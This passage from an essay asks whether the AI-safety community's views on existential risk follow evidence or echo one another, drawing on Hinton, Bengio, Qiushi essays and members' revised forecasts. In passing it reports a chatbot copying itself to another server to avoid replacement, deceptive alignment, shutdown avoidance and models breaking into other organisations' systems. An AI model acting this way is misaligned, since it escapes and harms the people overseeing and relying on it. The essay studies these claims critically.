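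### Did anyone reach the same view independently?

If anyone who understands AI can see the danger, some experts should notice it without the community's help and describe it in their own way. If the belief spreads mainly through contact with the community, people who adopt it should have met members first and should use the same words and examples as they do.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known converts. Both had spent decades on neural networks, and neither owed his career to AI safety's funders. They began warning the public in 2023, after seeing what the new language models could do. They didn't discover the danger alone, since Hinton had discussed the subject with Bostrom by 2015 and Bengio attended a Future of Life Institute conference in 2017. But they had heard the arguments for years without warning the public, which suggests that the new models did more to change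 their minds than the community did.

Some parts of Hinton's case are more independent than others. In a 2018 lecture, quoted in an excerpt from Robert Wright's *The God Test* (Fortune, 2026), Hinton said that language systems learn a great deal about language without anyone putting it there. That view came out of his own research. But in a 2025 lecture, described in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), he told the audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers planned to replace it, which he took as a sign that it didn't want to be shut down. Summerfield and colleagues warn against this kind of story from a safety test, so on this point Hinton is passing on the community's evidence.

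Hinton's best-known number isn't fully independent either. He said in 2024 that his own estimate of the existential threat was above 50%, but that he gave 10–20% to account for other people's views. Averaging is reasonable, but a reader who already knows his colleagues' views learns less from his figure than she might expect.

The evidence should also include experts who did not convert. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who rejects the idea that AI will take over. Counting him makes the two conversions less impressive, just as a claim made by ten people is less persuasive once a reader learns that ten others said nothing.

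In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (2026). The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to the China specialist Matt Sheehan, cited in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk.

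Coefficient Giving does not fund Qiushi, and its editors don't depend on the good opinion of LessWrong. By Miller's diversity condition, their agreement should therefore count for more than another signature from Berkeley. But there are several signs of contact:

- In July, Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (a title that asks who should take the blame if AI gets out of control), explained the danger on Qiushi's website with Bostrom's paperclip machine. Zhong also cited Hinton's 10–20%, along with Elon Musk's warnings and LeCun's doubts.
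- In August, Yu (2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Existential risk and frontier AI research"), passed on the definition of existential risk used at Bostrom's former institute in Oxford.
- In September, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the warnings from Anthropic's researchers drew attention in China. Policymakers there were already preparing for some of the same risks.

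The phrase "intelligence explosion" is standard in the safety literature, though jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take the original words more loosely, to mean a "burst" of intelligence.

Most of the essay is about governance, including deepfakes, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries, and only one sentence is about the threat to human survival. It criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and promotes a new AI organisation based in Shanghai. China has diplomatic reasons to present AI as a global danger that needs global rules. The essay doesn't call for slower development, and some readers treat it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

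The essay is also easy to count twice. Eleven days later, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), on Qiushi's website (2026), reprinted part of it, including the sentence about survival, so two headlines in the same month reported one opinion.

The essay shows that the idea can persuade people with very different interests, or at least seem useful to them, but it is poor evidence that anyone in China worked out the danger independently. To show that, a historian would need internal Chinese assessments that were written before Western warnings became well known and that don't follow Bostrom's reasoning.

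### Do members change their minds?

Haas expected experts to withdraw from policy debate if the evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. A milder test is whether community members revise particular beliefs in response to both reassuring and bad news. In an echo, beliefs should change mainly when leaders change theirs.

Some members have given up arguments that supported alarm. In *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a safety researcher describes realising that only "flimsy arguments" supported deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training while secretly pursuing its own goal. The researcher urged readers to ask where their belief in it had come from and, as Bayes' rule requires, whether their observations were more likely if the idea was true. Hubinger's move from theory to experiment is another revision, though he still puts the risk of extinction above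 10%.

Members have also revised their dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built an influential model that compared computers with brains and pointed to about 2050 for AI that would transform the world. Two years later she moved her own estimate to around 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* discusses why the model's forecast was off. One reader in that discussion had assumed that people predicted early dates because they hoped to live to see them, but now thought the bias had run the other way. If members chose later dates to sound respectable, social pressure made the community less alarmed than its evidence justified. The reader admitted that this explanation is hard to test.

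The heads of AI companies changed their positions on policy in September 2026. Di Wei (2026), in *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师* ("Pulling the plug won't help either: AI scares off an engineer"), reports that Dario Amodei had long favoured advancing AI and safety research together, but now wrote that companies must slow the growth of AI's abilities. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that he could pause training if necessary. Neither statement shows a change in how likely they think extinction is, and Altman's is about how much risk he would tolerate.

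After models from leading companies broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, far more employees of those companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" than had signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. But the later letter asked for much less, so the difference can't show how many people the incidents persuaded.

Sceptics read the same events differently. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, argues that the models' alarming remarks were only text generated in response to prompts. He adds that the developer had reportedly tuned the model to cooperate, which would make the exchanges between its copies less surprising. If he is right, the incidents show that AI can do harm, but not that it plots against people. An incident supports the community's theory only to the extent that it was more likely under that theory than under rival explanations.

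There is no good measure of whether community members' overall risk estimates respond to evidence. Among AI researchers in general, the median estimate was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, despite enormous progress in AI between those years. The members who revise their views most may also leave the community, as Torres did.

### How much is each test worth?

| Test | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts against events | Those who expected fast AI progress did best, though most of them were still too slow | Strong on the pace of progress, very weak on extinction |
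| Argument with sceptics | The concerned group defended its view but barely moved the sceptics | Moderate evidence against mere repetition, weak on who is right |
| Outside scrutiny | Critics found serious flaws, and one researcher behind several of the papers accepted many of them | Moderate reason to discount the number of papers on scheming |
| Arrival from outside | Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after new models appeared; Qiushi's warning followed contact with Western ideas | Moderate for the two scientists, weak for Qiushi |
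| Change of mind | Members revised some theories, dates and policies | Weak, because nobody has tracked their overall estimates |

The Forecasting Research Institute already has what it needs to begin a study that could improve on most of these results. In 2023 the 22 participants in its adversarial collaboration estimated how much the answers to various questions would change their view of the risk. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said real demonstrations would shift their views, and the concerned group said they would worry less if years passed without any.

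The Institute could ask judges with no ties to either side which of these questions the events of 2023–2026 have answered. It would then privately ask each participant for a new estimate. A random half would see how their own side's estimates had moved before answering, and the rest would see this afterward. With only 22 participants, the experiment could detect only a large effect, so the Institute should also run it on its standing panel, with new questions and a follow-up a year later.

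People whose beliefs follow the evidence should change their estimates by roughly the amount they predicted, whether or not they have seen their peers' answers. If their beliefs follow their peers instead, those who see the answers first should end up closer to their own side. Randomly choosing who sees the answers first can't undo three years of conversation with colleagues, so the study would probably understate the influence of peers. It would test sceptics in the same way. A superforecaster who said in 2023 that a certain demonstration would raise her estimate, and who has since seen it without changing her estimate, should be able to explain why.
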